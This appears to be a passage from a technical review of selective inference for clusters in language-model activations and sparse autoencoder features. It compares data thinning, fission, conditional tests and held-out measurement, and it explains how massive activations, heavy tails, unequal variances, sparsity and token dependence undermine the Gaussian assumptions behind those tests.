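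Data fission uses the copies Xᵢ + τZᵢ and Xᵢ − Zᵢ/τ, where Zᵢ is added noise with variance σ² and the analyst chooses τ > 0. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) points out that this is the same split up to scaling, with e = 1/(1 + τ²). Neufeld and colleagues use "fission" only for splits that leave the two parts dependent.

The researcher clusters the rows of U and gives row i of V the label of row i of U. This avoids assigning new observations to existing clusters, the step at which ordinary sample splitting fails. Given U, the labels are fixed and the noise in V is independent of them. The naive test on V, with variance (1 − e)σ², is therefore exact under the equal-means null H0, whatever algorithm formed the clusters.

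We can again take 100 draws from one Gaussian, with e = 1/2, and cut them at the median of the clustering copy. In the original data, the two halves lie about 1.13σ apart because the cut partly follows the original noise. In the test copy, multiplied by 2 to restore the scale, the gap varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.28σ, which matches the null distribution of an ordinary test for two groups of 50 with this much noise.

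The added noise reduces the information available for both clustering and testing. The distance between two groups, measured in standard deviations, is multiplied by √e in the clustering copy and by √(1 − e) in the test copy, so a larger e gives better clusters but a weaker test. With an even split, groups that were 4 standard deviations apart are only 2.8 apart in each copy.

The test also applies only to clusters formed on the noisy copy. Researchers cannot use thinning to test a taxonomy they have already built from the full activation vectors, because its labels depend on both copies.

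### A wrong noise level

If the analyst assumes a variance s² when the true one is σ², the two contributions to the covariance no longer cancel, and

Cov(Uᵢ, Vᵢ) = e(1 − e)(σ² − s²)

in each coordinate. For an even split the correlation between the copies is (σ² − s²)/(σ² + s²). The within-cluster estimate for one Gaussian cut in two is 0.36σ², which gives a correlation of 0.64/1.36 = 0.47. Observations in the upper half of the clustering copy then tend to lie high in the test copy too, so the false groups reappear there.

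Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024), in *Running in circles*, worked out how often this produces a false positive. They take n draws from a single Gaussian, let k-means cut the first copy in two, and apply a t-test to the second. If the copies have correlation ρ, the t statistic is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and mean

√n · |ρ| √(2/π) / √(1 − (2/π)ρ²).

For ρ = 0.47 and n = 100, the mean is 4.05, so a test at the 5% level rejects about 98% of the time. Their simulations, with samples of 50 to 1,000, agreed with the formula. The table applies the formula to n rows from one true group that the algorithm has split in half.

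| Assumed variance | How it could arise | Correlation | False rejections, n = 100 | False rejections, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36σ² | within-cluster estimate, one dimension | 0.47 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.90σ² | an estimate 10% too low | 0.05 | 7% | 99% |
| σ² | true value | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.125σ² | overall estimate, two groups 5σ apart in 50 dimensions | −0.06 | 8% | nearly 100% |
| 7.25σ² | overall estimate, the same groups in one dimension | −0.76 | 100% | 100% |

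With thinning, overestimating σ also causes false positives, whereas with conditioning it only reduces power. The overestimate makes the two copies negatively correlated, so observations that were high in the clustering copy tend to be low in the test copy, and a two-sided test counts this as a difference. In one dimension, a researcher could prevent this by rejecting only when the difference has the same sign in both copies, but no such remedy exists for an underestimate.

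The tolerance also shrinks as the sample grows. A 10% error in the variance barely matters with 100 rows, but it makes the test useless with 10,000 rows, which is a small number of tokens.

Hivert and colleagues found both kinds of bias in simulations. They first drew 300 points from one two-dimensional Gaussian, used k-means to find two clusters, and repeated this 1,000 times. Thinning with the true covariance or the overall estimate gave uniform p-values, while the within-cluster estimate gave p-values that were too small. They then drew data from two true groups and ran k-means with three clusters, which split one of the groups. Here the overall estimate also failed, and only the true within-group covariance kept the error rate at its nominal level.

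Thinning the data correctly is a circular problem, because the analyst must know the spread within the true groups, and measuring that spread requires knowing the groups.

Their attempt to avoid this circularity estimates a separate variance for each observation from its neighbours. For each observation, the method looks for a jump in the distances to all the others and treats it as the edge of that observation's group. In simulations with 100 observations from two groups, the error rate stayed at 5% only if the groups were more than about ten standard deviations apart. At separations below about three standard deviations, including zero, the method found edges that didn't exist and underestimated the variance. It therefore fails on data without any groups, which is the most important case for such a test. Larger samples did not help.

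### When the covariance is unknown

For a general covariance matrix Σ, the added noise must have covariance e(1 − e)Σ. If the analyst uses another matrix Σ′, the covariance between the copies is e(1 − e)(Σ − Σ′), so the direction of the error matters as well as its size. For example, if an analyst adds isotropic noise with the correct average variance, but the original noise has 20 times that variance in one direction, an even split leaves the copies with a correlation of 19/21, or 0.90, in that direction. K-means tends to divide data along the direction with the most variance, so false clusters are likely to be separated along the direction in which the copies are most correlated.

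No other way of adding noise solves this. *Decomposing Gaussians with Unknown Covariance* (Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues, 2024) proves that nobody can split a single Gaussian vector with two or more coordinates into informative independent parts without knowing its covariance, Σ. The proof uses the matrix of products of the vector's coordinates. If the mean is known, this matrix holds all the information that one observation gives about Σ, and it follows a Wishart distribution with one degree of freedom. The paper shows that the only way to rebuild such a matrix from independent parts without knowing Σ would be to add them, and earlier mathematical work had established that it is not a sum of independent parts.

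With several observations from the same distribution, a split is possible. For two rows, the combinations

(X₁ + X₂)/√2 and (X₁ − X₂)/√2

are independent and both have covariance Σ, whatever Σ is. Dharamshi and colleagues generalise this to n rows by multiplying the data matrix by any n × n orthogonal matrix, which rotates the rows into one another. Ordinary sample splitting is the special case in which the matrix only reorders the rows.

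This method does not help after clustering because, as Chen and Gao note, the new rows mix the old ones, so an observation in one part has no counterpart in the other. In the two-row example, neither combination corresponds to a single token. The method also requires all the rows to have the same mean, which is false whenever there are real groups. For rows with different means, Dharamshi and colleagues stack the whole data set into one long vector and treat it as a single observation.

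The remaining option is fission in the narrow sense, in which the analyst adds noise with any chosen covariance to make two dependent copies of the data. The analyst then tests the second copy using its distribution given the first. That distribution depends on the unknown Σ, so the analyst has to estimate Σ or restrict its form.

Dharamshi and colleagues did this to cluster scalp electrodes by the brain activity they record, which is similar to clustering features by how they fire together. The recording for one person covers 64 electrodes and 256 time points within one second. They estimated the correlations between electrodes from the first part, built a hierarchical clustering from them, and chose the number of clusters that maximized the likelihood of the second part given the first. They found five clusters, three of which correspond to large regions of the head.

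The method works here because the model describes all dependence over time with a single parameter. By contrast, an unrestricted covariance matrix for the 1,536 coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B has about 1.2 million free entries. The analysis selects a clustering but does not give a p-value for the difference between two clusters.

### Power, assumptions and ease of use

Conditioning and splitting lose information in different ways. A conditional test clusters the full data, so its clusters are as good as the algorithm can make them. Almost all the evidence remains for the test when the test statistic is far from the edge of the truncation set, but very little remains when it is near the edge, and Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that confidence intervals from such tests can be infinitely wide on average. Thinning always reserves a share 1 − e of the information for the test. This avoids the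 worst case, but the share stays the same even when the groups are so obvious that the algorithm could have found them with far less data.

Neufeld and colleagues show this trade-off on regression trees, which divide observations into regions with similar outcomes. They simulated 1,000 data sets of 200 observations at each of three signal strengths and gave every method the true noise level. Conditioning recovered the true regions best, but its intervals were often very wide when the signal was weak. As the signal grew, its median interval became shorter than the intervals from thinning.

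Randomised conditional inference adds noise before the selection, as thinning does, but then tests the full data, conditional on what was selected. For the same quality of selection, it gave narrower intervals than thinning. However, each selection algorithm requires deriving a new distribution, and the review's examples cover regression models, trees and contrasts between groups, but not clustering.

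Conditioning requires weaker assumptions than thinning when the noise is Gaussian with an unknown level or covariance. Yun and Barber's test handles an unknown level, and Chen and Gao's handles an unknown covariance if the two clusters together have at least p + 2 rows, though both test H0' rather than H0. Thinning does not require Gaussian data, and versions exist for counts and several other families, but each version requires the family to be correct and any scale parameter to be known. *Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning* (2026) reports that recent work loosens these requirements, but with guarantees that hold only in large samples.

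Thinning is much easier to use than conditioning on the clusters, because it works with any clustering algorithm and any preprocessing of the first copy, and standard software can run the test. Efficient conditional tests exist mainly for k-means and hierarchical clustering. The conditional k-means test in the review also fixes every intermediate step of the algorithm, which made its results surprisingly sensitive to the random starting point. Thinning is also affected by randomness, since two researchers who add different noise to the same data can get different clusters and therefore test different hypotheses.

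Neufeld and colleagues also compared the methods on gene counts from blood cells of known types. A positive control contained 1,999 cells of two types. Each method formed two clusters and then tested 1,000 genes one at a time. All the methods recovered the cell types almost perfectly.

| Method | Genes with p < 0.01 | Of these, also found by the naive test |
|---|---|---|
| Naive test | 800 | 800 |
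| Thinning, Poisson counts | 714 | 703 |
| Thinning, negative binomial counts | 693 | 682 |
| Conditioning on the clusters | 686 | 633 |
| Fission, negative binomial counts | 644 | 570 |

The Poisson and negative binomial models differ in how much they let counts vary around their mean. Poisson thinning found more genes, which might reflect more power or more false positives. A negative control of 1,000 cells of a single type points to false positives, because both thinning methods gave p-values that were too small on it, though less so than the naive test. The conditional test's p-values were close to uniform, even though the data clearly violated its Gaussian assumption. But small changes in how the researchers built the negative control made this test perform much worse.

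### Measuring the same features on new text

Thinning creates an artificial second copy of the data because most data sets contain only one measurement of each unit. Interpretability researchers can often take a real second measurement. This does not work for a single token, because its activation vector would be the same again, but a sparse autoencoder feature has an activation on every text. Researchers can therefore cluster features on one half of a corpus and test the same features on the other half. Each feature keeps its cluster label, and researchers do not need to add noise or know the noise level.

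Dharamshi and colleagues warn against a superficially similar idea, splitting the columns of a data matrix, because one set of columns may carry no information about another. Here the columns are texts. If both halves are random samples from the same source, a feature's typical behaviour is the same in both, so each half is informative about the other.

The halves must be independent, so each document has to go entirely into one half. Tokens from the same document share a topic and a style, so if a document were split across both halves, chance patterns in the first would reappear in the second. Both halves should also be outside the autoencoder's training data for the conclusion to hold for new text.

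For each document in the second half, one can compute a single number, such as how often two features from the same cluster fire together minus how often two features from different clusters do. An ordinary t-test can then check whether this number averages zero across documents. The features do not have to be independent, because the sample consists of documents. With thousands of documents, the average is usually close to Gaussian even though the activations are not.

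The null hypothesis is that, over all text of this kind, features in the same cluster fire together no more often than features in different clusters. If the clusters came only from accidents in the first half of the data, the null is true and the test is valid. But the null can also be false when there are no separate groups. Suppose the features form one continuous cloud, in which neighbouring features fire together slightly more often than distant ones. Any cut through the cloud keeps more neighbours together than a random division would, so features in the same cluster will also fire together more often in new text. With 25,000 documents in the test half, an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations gives a t statistic of about 3.

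With a second measurement, the only noise is the variation that comes from the choice of texts, not the variation among members of one kind. Every stable difference between two features therefore becomes part of their true means. The common-mean null H0' would then require all the features in the two clusters to have exactly the same long-run behaviour, which is hardly ever plausible.

Hivert and colleagues' formula gives the size of this effect. Suppose 100 features have long-run averages that follow a single Gaussian, and the variance due to the choice of texts equals the variance of these averages. The measurements from the two halves then have a correlation of 0.5. If a researcher uses the first half to split the features into two clusters and runs a t-test across features on the second half, the test rejects about 99% of the time. The same thing happens in thinning when the assumed noise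 level is too low.

Repeated measurement is therefore better at ruling clusters out than at establishing them. If features fire rarely, a few documents can determine which ones appear together, and a cluster based on such coincidences should disappear in the second half of the data. A cluster that survives reflects stable differences between features, but the features may differ only by degree rather than form separate groups.

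Two measurements can also supply the noise estimate that a conditional test needs. Y₁ and Y₂ are the measurements of one feature on the two halves, both using the same summary, such as its average activation on each of several kinds of text. If the noise is Gaussian and equally large in both halves, then (Y₁ + Y₂)/2 and (Y₁ − Y₂)/2 are independent and have the same noise variance, and the second has mean zero. A researcher can cluster the averages and estimate the noise from the differences, which satisfies Gao and colleagues' requirement that the estimate come from independent data. The known-σ test then applies to H0 itself, again with noise meaning only the variation between texts. But the test also assumes independent rows, and features measured on the same documents are not independent. Giving each feature its own sample of documents would fix this but require much more text.

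Li and colleagues test their lobes with a related design, using a different property of the same features, their decoder directions, as the second measurement. Their null hypothesis is that a feature's lobe is unrelated to its direction. Rejecting it shows that features that fire together also tend to point in similar directions, which would be equally true of a continuous cloud cut in two. Splitting their 50,000 documents in half would also check whether the lobes depend on the choice of text.

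## Where network activations break the Gaussian model

The conditional tests assume independent Gaussian noise with the same covariance in every row. Whether activations meet these assumptions depends first on where the noise comes from.

### What is random

The noise in token activation vectors comes from the choice of text, since the network itself adds none. Each draw picks a kind of content and then a token of that kind, and μᵢ is the average vector over all tokens of that kind.

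μᵢ depends on what counts as a kind. The difference between French nouns and French verbs is noise if French text is one kind, but a difference in true means if nouns and verbs are separate kinds. Ordinary web text has no settled division into kinds, so μᵢ is only as definite as the researcher's idea of them. The researcher can make it definite by controlling the sampling, for example by writing hundreds of prompts from each of several templates and letting μᵢ be the average for a template.

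Decoder directions change only when the autoencoder is retrained with a new random seed or new data, not when it is run on new text. Over many such retrainings, μᵢ would be the average direction of a feature. But each run returns its features in a new order, and some may have no counterpart in other runs, so this average exists only for features that can be matched across runs. With a single trained autoencoder, there are no runs to average over, so μᵢ does not have this meaning. One can still treat the features as draws from a population of possible features and test whether their directions form one Gaussian cloud. The p-value is then evidence about the shape of that cloud, not about whether another autoencoder would have the same clusters.

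| Row of the data | What a repetition would change | True mean μᵢ | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token activation vector | the text | average over tokens of the same kind | differences among tokens of that kind |
| Decoder direction | the training seed or training data | average direction of a matched feature | differences between trainings |
| Activation pattern of a feature | the texts in the columns | the feature's long-run response | chance in the choice of texts |
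| Embedding of a feature's explanation | the wording of the explanation | average over possible explanations | differences in wording |

The Gaussian assumption concerns how tokens spread around μᵢ, the mean of their own kind, so checking it requires tokens of a single kind. *RDQ* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, reports that 27 of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B fail a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether a sample fits a given distribution. (It lists six layers that pass, so the count should be 26.) One of the failing layers has a distribution with two peaks, but two Gaussian groups with different means can also produce two peaks, and the conditional tests allow for any number of groups.

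### Enormous values in a few coordinates

Some activation vectors contain a few values, called massive activations, that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined them in seven Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). They always occur in the same few coordinates, and almost only at the first token of a text or at delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. In each model, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produce them when placed first.

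In Qwen3 8B, massive activations appear in the seventh of 36 layers and vanish in the last two, so a researcher who clusters vectors from a middle layer will nearly always encounter them. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds the same early onset in the much smaller Pythia 160M. The activations persist because of the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the massive activations in layer 25 of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model disappeared when the residual connections were removed.

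Massive activations also depend very little on the content of the input. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a single input coordinate, whose position is fixed for each model. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the affected tokens keep nearly the same properties across inputs and layers.

Suppose that one token in 256 is the first of its text, and that one of its 1,536 coordinates lies 1,000σ above the usual value, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. Putting these tokens in their own cluster removes about 3,900σ² of scatter per row, averaged over all rows, while the noise in all coordinates totals only 1,536σ² per row. With K = 2, k-means would almost certainly separate first tokens from all the others. A test would correctly reject the common-mean null H0', but the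 clusters would reflect position in the text, not meaning. The first tokens would also raise the overall estimate of the noise variance to 3.5 times its true value, which makes differences between other clusters harder to detect.

The size of the largest activations depends on the architecture. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, and the largest activation in their standard version was 3,818. Adding a normalisation step at the output of each block reduced it to 520, and a variant of that design reduced it to 92. Both modified models predicted text at least as well as the standard one.

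In a model with massive activations, the simplest precaution is to drop first tokens and delimiters before clustering. This rule depends only on a token's position and identity, so it does not select rows by the values under test.

### Heavy tails

Excess kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's variance comes from rare, extreme values. It is 0 for a Gaussian, 1 for a t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom and 6 for one with 5 degrees of freedom.

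How close activations are to Gaussian depends heavily on where in the network they are measured. *Expected Attention* (2025) finds that the vectors entering the feed-forward blocks of several language models are mostly single-peaked and roughly Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers. It also cites an earlier finding that values inside the blocks have sharper peaks and heavier tails. *Sliding Networks* (2026) reports a stronger contrast in a small model trained for the study. Excess kurtosis was between 29 and 79 inside the first feed-forward block, while its median was −0.12 in the residual stream just after that block.

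*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some departure from the Gaussian model in the residual stream as well. Multiplying a vector by a dense rotation matrix averages over its coordinates, which scales the excess kurtosis by a factor of order 1/d for d coordinates. Residual connections let part of the vector bypass this averaging, so extreme values can accumulate from layer to layer. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) compared models with 1.5 billion parameters and found that a modified architecture lowered the kurtosis of some activations, in some cases by orders of magnitude, with the same training loss.

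The figures from *Sliding Networks* describe the distribution of values across the coordinates of one vector. The tests depend on the distribution of one coordinate across tokens of the same kind, which can be very different. For example, a row from a multivariate t distribution is a Gaussian row multiplied by its own random factor. If the Gaussian part is isotropic, the coordinates within each row look Gaussian because they share the same factor. But the factor varies across rows, so every coordinate has heavy tails. Excess kurtosis near zero within each vector therefore does not show that the tests' Gaussian assumption holds.

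Yun and Barber simulated how heavy-tailed data affect their own test. They drew 30 rows with two coordinates each from t distributions with 5 or 10 degrees of freedom, all with mean zero, and clustered them with average linkage. The p-values were too small in both cases, and more so with 5 degrees of freedom. The known-σ test did about as badly with the overall noise estimate, and worse with the within-cluster estimate.

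Chen and Gao ran a similar check on their test for an unknown covariance. They drew 200 rows from multivariate t distributions with the same degrees of freedom and made every pair of coordinates correlated. The test kept the error rate at its nominal level after k-means but rejected the true null too often after average linkage.

The difference probably comes from where each algorithm splits the data. If one splits a one-dimensional Gaussian sample at its centre, the difference between the halves' means accounts for 2/π, or 64%, of the total scatter. For a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, the share is only 54%, because more of the scatter comes from points far out in each half. K-means tends to split a cloud near its middle, so heavy tails make the halves look less separated than Gaussian halves, and the p-values rise. Average linkage tends to leave outlying points in small clusters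 of their own, which lie further from the rest than they would under Gaussian noise, and Chen and Gao tested average-linkage clusters with as few as three members.

The good result for k-means should not be generalized to every kind of outlier, because k-means also puts outliers as extreme as massive activations in a separate cluster. The heaviest tails in these simulations have an excess kurtosis of 6, far below the 29 to 79 that *Sliding Networks* measured inside a feed-forward block, although those figures describe the coordinates of single vectors.

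### Unequal variances across directions

Yun and Barber's test requires isotropic noise. *EigenTrack* (2025), a paper on detecting false statements by language models, argues that activations are close to isotropic because layer normalisation and the usual training methods leave the coordinates of an activation vector only weakly correlated. It concludes that a model of pure noise with equal variances is a good baseline.

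The argument from normalisation is weak because layer normalisation rescales each vector using its own coordinates and does not limit how the coordinates vary together across tokens. A set of normalised vectors could even lie along a single line. *EigenTrack* itself reports that the activations for factual text depart from the baseline because a few directions stand out from the noise. Massive activations also create very unequal variances if the data include first tokens.

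Chen and Gao measured how unequal variances affect the error rate, using the same simulations without groups in which the naive test nearly always rejected. The table gives the median rejection rate after k-means at the 5% level over all combinations of the numbers of rows and coordinates, with the highest rate in brackets. They ran 600 simulations for each combination, so a valid test should usually reject in between 3.3% and 6.7% of them. The second column, calculated from the covariance matrices, gives the largest variance in any direction divided by the average variance, first for 2 coordinates and then for 100, the smallest and largest numbers they used.

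| Covariance | Widest direction relative to average | Yun and Barber's test | Chen and Gao's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 1 and 1 | 5.6% (7.5%) | 5.3% (6.4%) |
| Correlation of 0.6 between neighbours, fading with distance | 1.6 and 4.0 | 11.4% (17.5%) | 4.8% (6.5%) |
| One direction with six times the variance of the others | 1.7 and 5.7 | 12.5% (16.2%) | 4.8% (6.4%) |
| Correlation of 0.5 between all pairs | 1.5 and 50.5 | 17.7% (71.4%) | 4.9% (7.0%) |

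Yun and Barber's test compares the gap between clusters with a single noise level averaged over all directions. That average is too low for the direction of greatest variance, where k-means tends to split the data. When all pairs of coordinates are correlated, the mismatch grows with the number of coordinates, so the rate of 71.4% probably comes from one of the larger data sets. Yun and Barber had already seen inflated error rates with only two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances 1 and 2.

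Data thinning with a covariance estimated from the whole data set rejected only about 2% of the time in the same simulations. But all the rows in those simulations came from one group, and Hivert and colleagues found that the whole-data estimate fails when the data contain real groups and the algorithm splits one of them.

Chen and Gao's test does not assume equal variances, but it still requires Gaussian rows. Its proof relies on the fact that mixing the centred rows with a random rotation does not change the distribution of the data. When the rows are independent, only Gaussian noise has this symmetry.

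### Exact zeros and unit lengths

The activation patterns of sparse autoencoder features are full of exact zeros, and Chen and Gao simulated a mild version of this. They shifted Gaussian rows so that 5% or 15% of the values in each coordinate fell below zero, then set those values to zero. With 5% zeros, their test rejected a true null at most 7.1% of the time after k-means and at most 7.4% after average linkage. They give no such maximum for 15%. A feature that fires on one input in a hundred is zero on 99% of inputs, far more than in these simulations.

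Zeros also make the noise variance depend on the mean. If a feature fires with probability q and always at strength 1, its activation has mean q and variance q(1 − q). A feature that fires on 1% of inputs then has nearly ten times the variance of one that fires on 0.1%, so a cluster of frequent features and a cluster of rare ones cannot share one covariance matrix. Features that are zero on every sampled input have identical rows, and a cluster of them has no scatter.

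Taking logarithms or square roots does not spread out the zeros, because any transformation sends all of them to the same value. Adding up activations over long blocks of text works better. The number of times a rare feature fires in a block has a skewness of about one divided by the square root of the expected number, so a feature that fires on one token in 1,000 needs blocks of about 100,000 tokens to bring the skewness down to 0.1. If the firings are independent, the square roots of such counts also have nearly the same variance for all features, about 1/4. Real features often fire several times in one document and not at all in the next, so they would need even longer blocks.

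Autoencoders commonly fix the length of each decoder direction at 1, whereas the length of a Gaussian vector varies. This difference matters little by itself in many dimensions, because the length of an isotropic Gaussian vector with 1,536 coordinates varies by only about 1.8%. But if most of the variance lies in two directions, vectors of fixed length form something close to a ring instead of a Gaussian cloud. The lack of independence between directions is a bigger problem. An autoencoder learns all its directions together to produce one reconstruction, so the direction of one feature affects which directions are useful for the others.

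### Unequal noise between clusters and dependent tokens

Two clusters can both be perfectly Gaussian and still have different amounts of noise. First tokens are an extreme case. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the vectors of tokens with massive activations point in almost exactly the same direction, with cosine similarities close to 1. Once all vectors are scaled to the same length, a cluster of these tokens has hardly any spread, while a cluster of ordinary words has a lot.

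The effect of unequal variances depends on whether the smaller or larger cluster has the higher variance. Suppose two groups, fixed in advance, have equal means in one coordinate. One has 100 rows and a variance of 4, and the other has 900 rows and a variance of 1. A test that assumes a common variance estimates it at about 1.3 and, at the 5% level, rejects the true null about 25% of the time. If the variances are swapped, the rate drops to about 0.1%. Small, loose clusters are therefore the most likely to give false positives, and average linkage often produces them.

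Tokens from the same context are not independent either. If any two tokens in a 256-token context have a correlation of 0.05 in some coordinate, the variance of the context's average is 1 + 255 × 0.05 = 13.75 times what it would be for independent tokens. If each of two fixed groups consisted of many whole contexts, a test that assumes independence would reject a true null about 60% of the time. The 0.05 is only illustrative, and clusters usually mix tokens from many contexts, which weakens the effect. But a clustering algorithm is likely to group tokens from the same document because they resemble each other.

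### Preparing activations for a test

The simplest remedy for dependence is to sample one token per context. Conditional tests for dependent rows exist, but text is plentiful, and a sample with one token from each of 10,000 documents needs no model of the dependence. The token should come from a random position, excluding first tokens and delimiters. Near-duplicate documents would still cause some dependence, so they are worth removing too.

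Activation data also often have more coordinates than rows. Li and colleagues had about 16,000 features and 50,000 documents, so a matrix with one row per feature and one column per document would have about three times as many columns as rows. With so many columns, any two groups of rows can typically be separated perfectly along some direction. Chen and Gao's test therefore needs at least p + 2 rows in the two clusters, where p is the number of columns.

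Projecting the data onto the leading principal components reduces the number of coordinates by keeping only the directions with the most variance. It is safest to compute these directions from other data, because they are then fixed in advance and independent Gaussian rows remain independent and Gaussian after the projection. If H0' holds for the full vectors, it also holds for the projected ones, so rejecting it after the projection is also evidence against it in the full space. A large p-value is less informative about the full space, because the clusters may differ in a direction that the projection removed.

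Chen and Gao used this approach on drug reviews. They reduced a 384-coordinate text embedding of each review to 20 principal components, computed from reviews outside the tested data set. K-means split 300 reviews of drugs for depression, birth control and acne into three clusters, each with at least 91% of its reviews about one condition. Their test gave p-values of 0.005 or less for all three pairs of clusters. For the reviews by unhappy users of birth control, it gave a p-value of 0.14, whereas the naive test had given a highly significant result. These results are encouraging, but they come from only two data sets.

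The simulations also computed the principal components from the same rows that were tested, reducing 50 or 200 coordinates to 5 or 10. The error rate after k-means stayed at its nominal level. Those rows were Gaussian before the reduction, so the result does not show that principal components make non-Gaussian data suitable for the test.

Projecting activations onto principal components computed from other data sometimes makes them closer to Gaussian. Each component is a weighted sum of many coordinates, and a sum of many weakly dependent values is closer to Gaussian than the values themselves. But no projection removes a random factor shared by a whole row, so rows from a multivariate t distribution keep their heavy tails. And if the other data include first tokens, the leading component will put most of its weight on the coordinates with massive activations.

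Dividing each vector by its length removes such a shared factor completely if the true mean is zero, and approximately if the mean is small. Llama and Qwen models apply the same rescaling before each block, which is another reason to use it. The researcher then has to cluster the rescaled vectors, and the null hypothesis concerns their means. Two kinds of token whose vectors differ only in length would no longer count as different.

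### Continuous variation without groups

Suppose that the feeling expressed by tokens varies continuously from hostile to friendly, and that a layer represents it as position along a line. Each token has its own true mean, and there are no groups. K-means with K = 2 splits the line in the middle. The two halves have different average means, so H0 and H0' are both false and a rejection is correct. A researcher could still wrongly describe the halves as two separate categories, because the test does not distinguish separate groups from a divided continuum.

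How often a test rejects in this situation depends on how it handles the noise. If the true means have a Gaussian spread along the line and the noise is isotropic, the data look exactly like a single group with extra variance in one direction, so the simulations with one wide direction also describe this case. When the means contributed five times as much variance along the line as the noise did, Yun and Barber's test rejected in a median of 12.5% of simulations. Chen and Gao's test stayed at 4.8% because it treats all of the spread as part of the unknown covariance.

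Other shapes can also lead Chen and Gao's test to reject. In one dimension with two clusters, the test compares the share of scatter that lies between the clusters with the shares in Gaussian samples that the algorithm splits into the same two clusters. This share is about 64% for a Gaussian sample cut at its centre and 75% for points spread evenly along a line with little noise. In Gaussian samples of 100 rows, the share has a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points, so 75% is more than three standard deviations too high. With 10,000 rows, the standard deviation is only 0.34 points. The test estimates its p-value by simulation. If the simulation explores enough alternative data sets, the test would then reject an evenly filled line almost every time.

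A curved set of activations can be even further from Gaussian. For example, a layer might represent the hours of the day as points spread evenly around a ring. K-means with two clusters cuts the ring along a diameter. The difference between the two halves' means then accounts for 81% of the variance perpendicular to the cut, even though the points form no separate groups.

Separate groups, unlike a continuum, have few points between them. To look for such a gap, a researcher can draw a line through the two cluster averages, project new tokens onto it, and check whether their density dips in the middle. Held-out data is valid for this check, though not for comparing averages, because the new tokens don't need cluster labels. Neither a single Gaussian cloud nor an evenly filled line produces a dip. The check can miss groups that lie close together, since two equally large Gaussian groups with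 the same spread produce a dip only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. It can also find a dip when there is no gap, as with points spread evenly around a ring, which are denser near the ends of a diameter than near its middle when projected onto it.

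## Other choices made with the same data

A selective p-value corrects only for the choices it conditions on. The tests described so far condition on the result of running one clustering algorithm, with fixed settings, on one data matrix. Most analyses involve more decisions. A researcher might compare several layers, drop some outliers, increase the number of clusters until the groups look meaningful, and then test the two clusters furthest apart. If the same activations guided these decisions, each can make the p-value too small.

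| Choice based on the tested data | Does a published test condition on it? |
|---|---|
| Number of clusters | No, but simulation-based tests can include an automatic rule |
| Starting point of a single k-means run | Yes |
| Best of several k-means runs | No, but simulation-based tests can include it |
| Layer of the network | No |
| Outlier removal or selection of columns | Yes, for a few standard methods |
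| Principal components or an encoder fitted to the same rows | No |
| Pair of clusters with the largest or smallest distance | Yes, for k-means |
| Pair of clusters whose texts look interesting | No |

### Number of clusters, starting points and layer

Researchers often try several values of K and keep the one with the best quality score. *Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (Miyata et al., 2026) leaves this kind of model selection to future work, although its test covers many other steps. For regression, *Statistical Test for Feature Selection Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2024) describes a test that remains valid when researchers use the data to choose the sequence of processing steps, so a similar test for clustering may be possible.

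Simulation can already correct for choosing K with an automatic rule. When there are more than two clusters, Yun and Barber's test reruns the clustering algorithm on thousands of alternative data sets and keeps those that return the observed clusters. If the rule for choosing K is rerun on each data set as well, the p-value also accounts for that choice. This doesn't work when a person chooses K by looking at a plot, because they can't repeat that judgement 8,000 times.

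K-means also needs starting centres. Chen and Witten's exact test conditions on every assignment the algorithm makes, so it covers a single run from a random start. Standard software often does several runs and keeps the one with the least scatter within clusters. The test does not condition on this selection, but a simulation can include it by repeating all the runs with the same random seeds.

A test that accounts for the choice of layer would need a joint model of several layers, because their vectors come from the same tokens. The Bonferroni correction avoids the need for this model by dividing the significance level by the number of candidates. For the 36 layers of Qwen3 8B, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0014. Without a correction, 36 independent tests would give at least one false positive 84% of the time, though the true figure is lower because neighbouring layers resemble each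 other. Bonferroni is valid however the researcher picks the layer, even by eye, as long as the list of candidates was complete beforehand. The same correction works for a list of values of K.

An easier remedy is to use new text for the test. A researcher can choose the layer, K and the preprocessing on one set of documents, then cluster and test a second set with those settings fixed, so that the choice of settings doesn't invalidate the test. The new clusters still need a selective test, because using held-out data doesn't make an ordinary test of cluster labels valid.

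### Many pairs of clusters

K clusters form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and a researcher who tests all of them needs a correction for that as well.

| Clusters | Pairs | Bonferroni threshold at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.0011 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.00026 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.00004 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.0000001 |

The last threshold would also take a lot of computation to reach. A p-value computed by ranking the observed data set among N simulated ones cannot be below 1/(N + 1), so each pair would need about ten million simulated data sets.

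The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the rejections. It compares the i-th smallest of m p-values with 0.05 · i/m. If a tenth of the pairs had very small p-values, the threshold would be about 0.005 for any number of clusters. However, the standard guarantee requires the p-values to be independent or to have a particular kind of positive dependence, and p-values from pairs that share a cluster may not meet this condition.

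Yun and He replace the separate comparisons with one joint test in *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering*. If it includes all K clusters, the null hypothesis is that they all have the same average true mean. With known σ, the test statistic is

T = (1/σ) · √( Σₖ nₖ ‖x̄ₖ − x̄‖² ),

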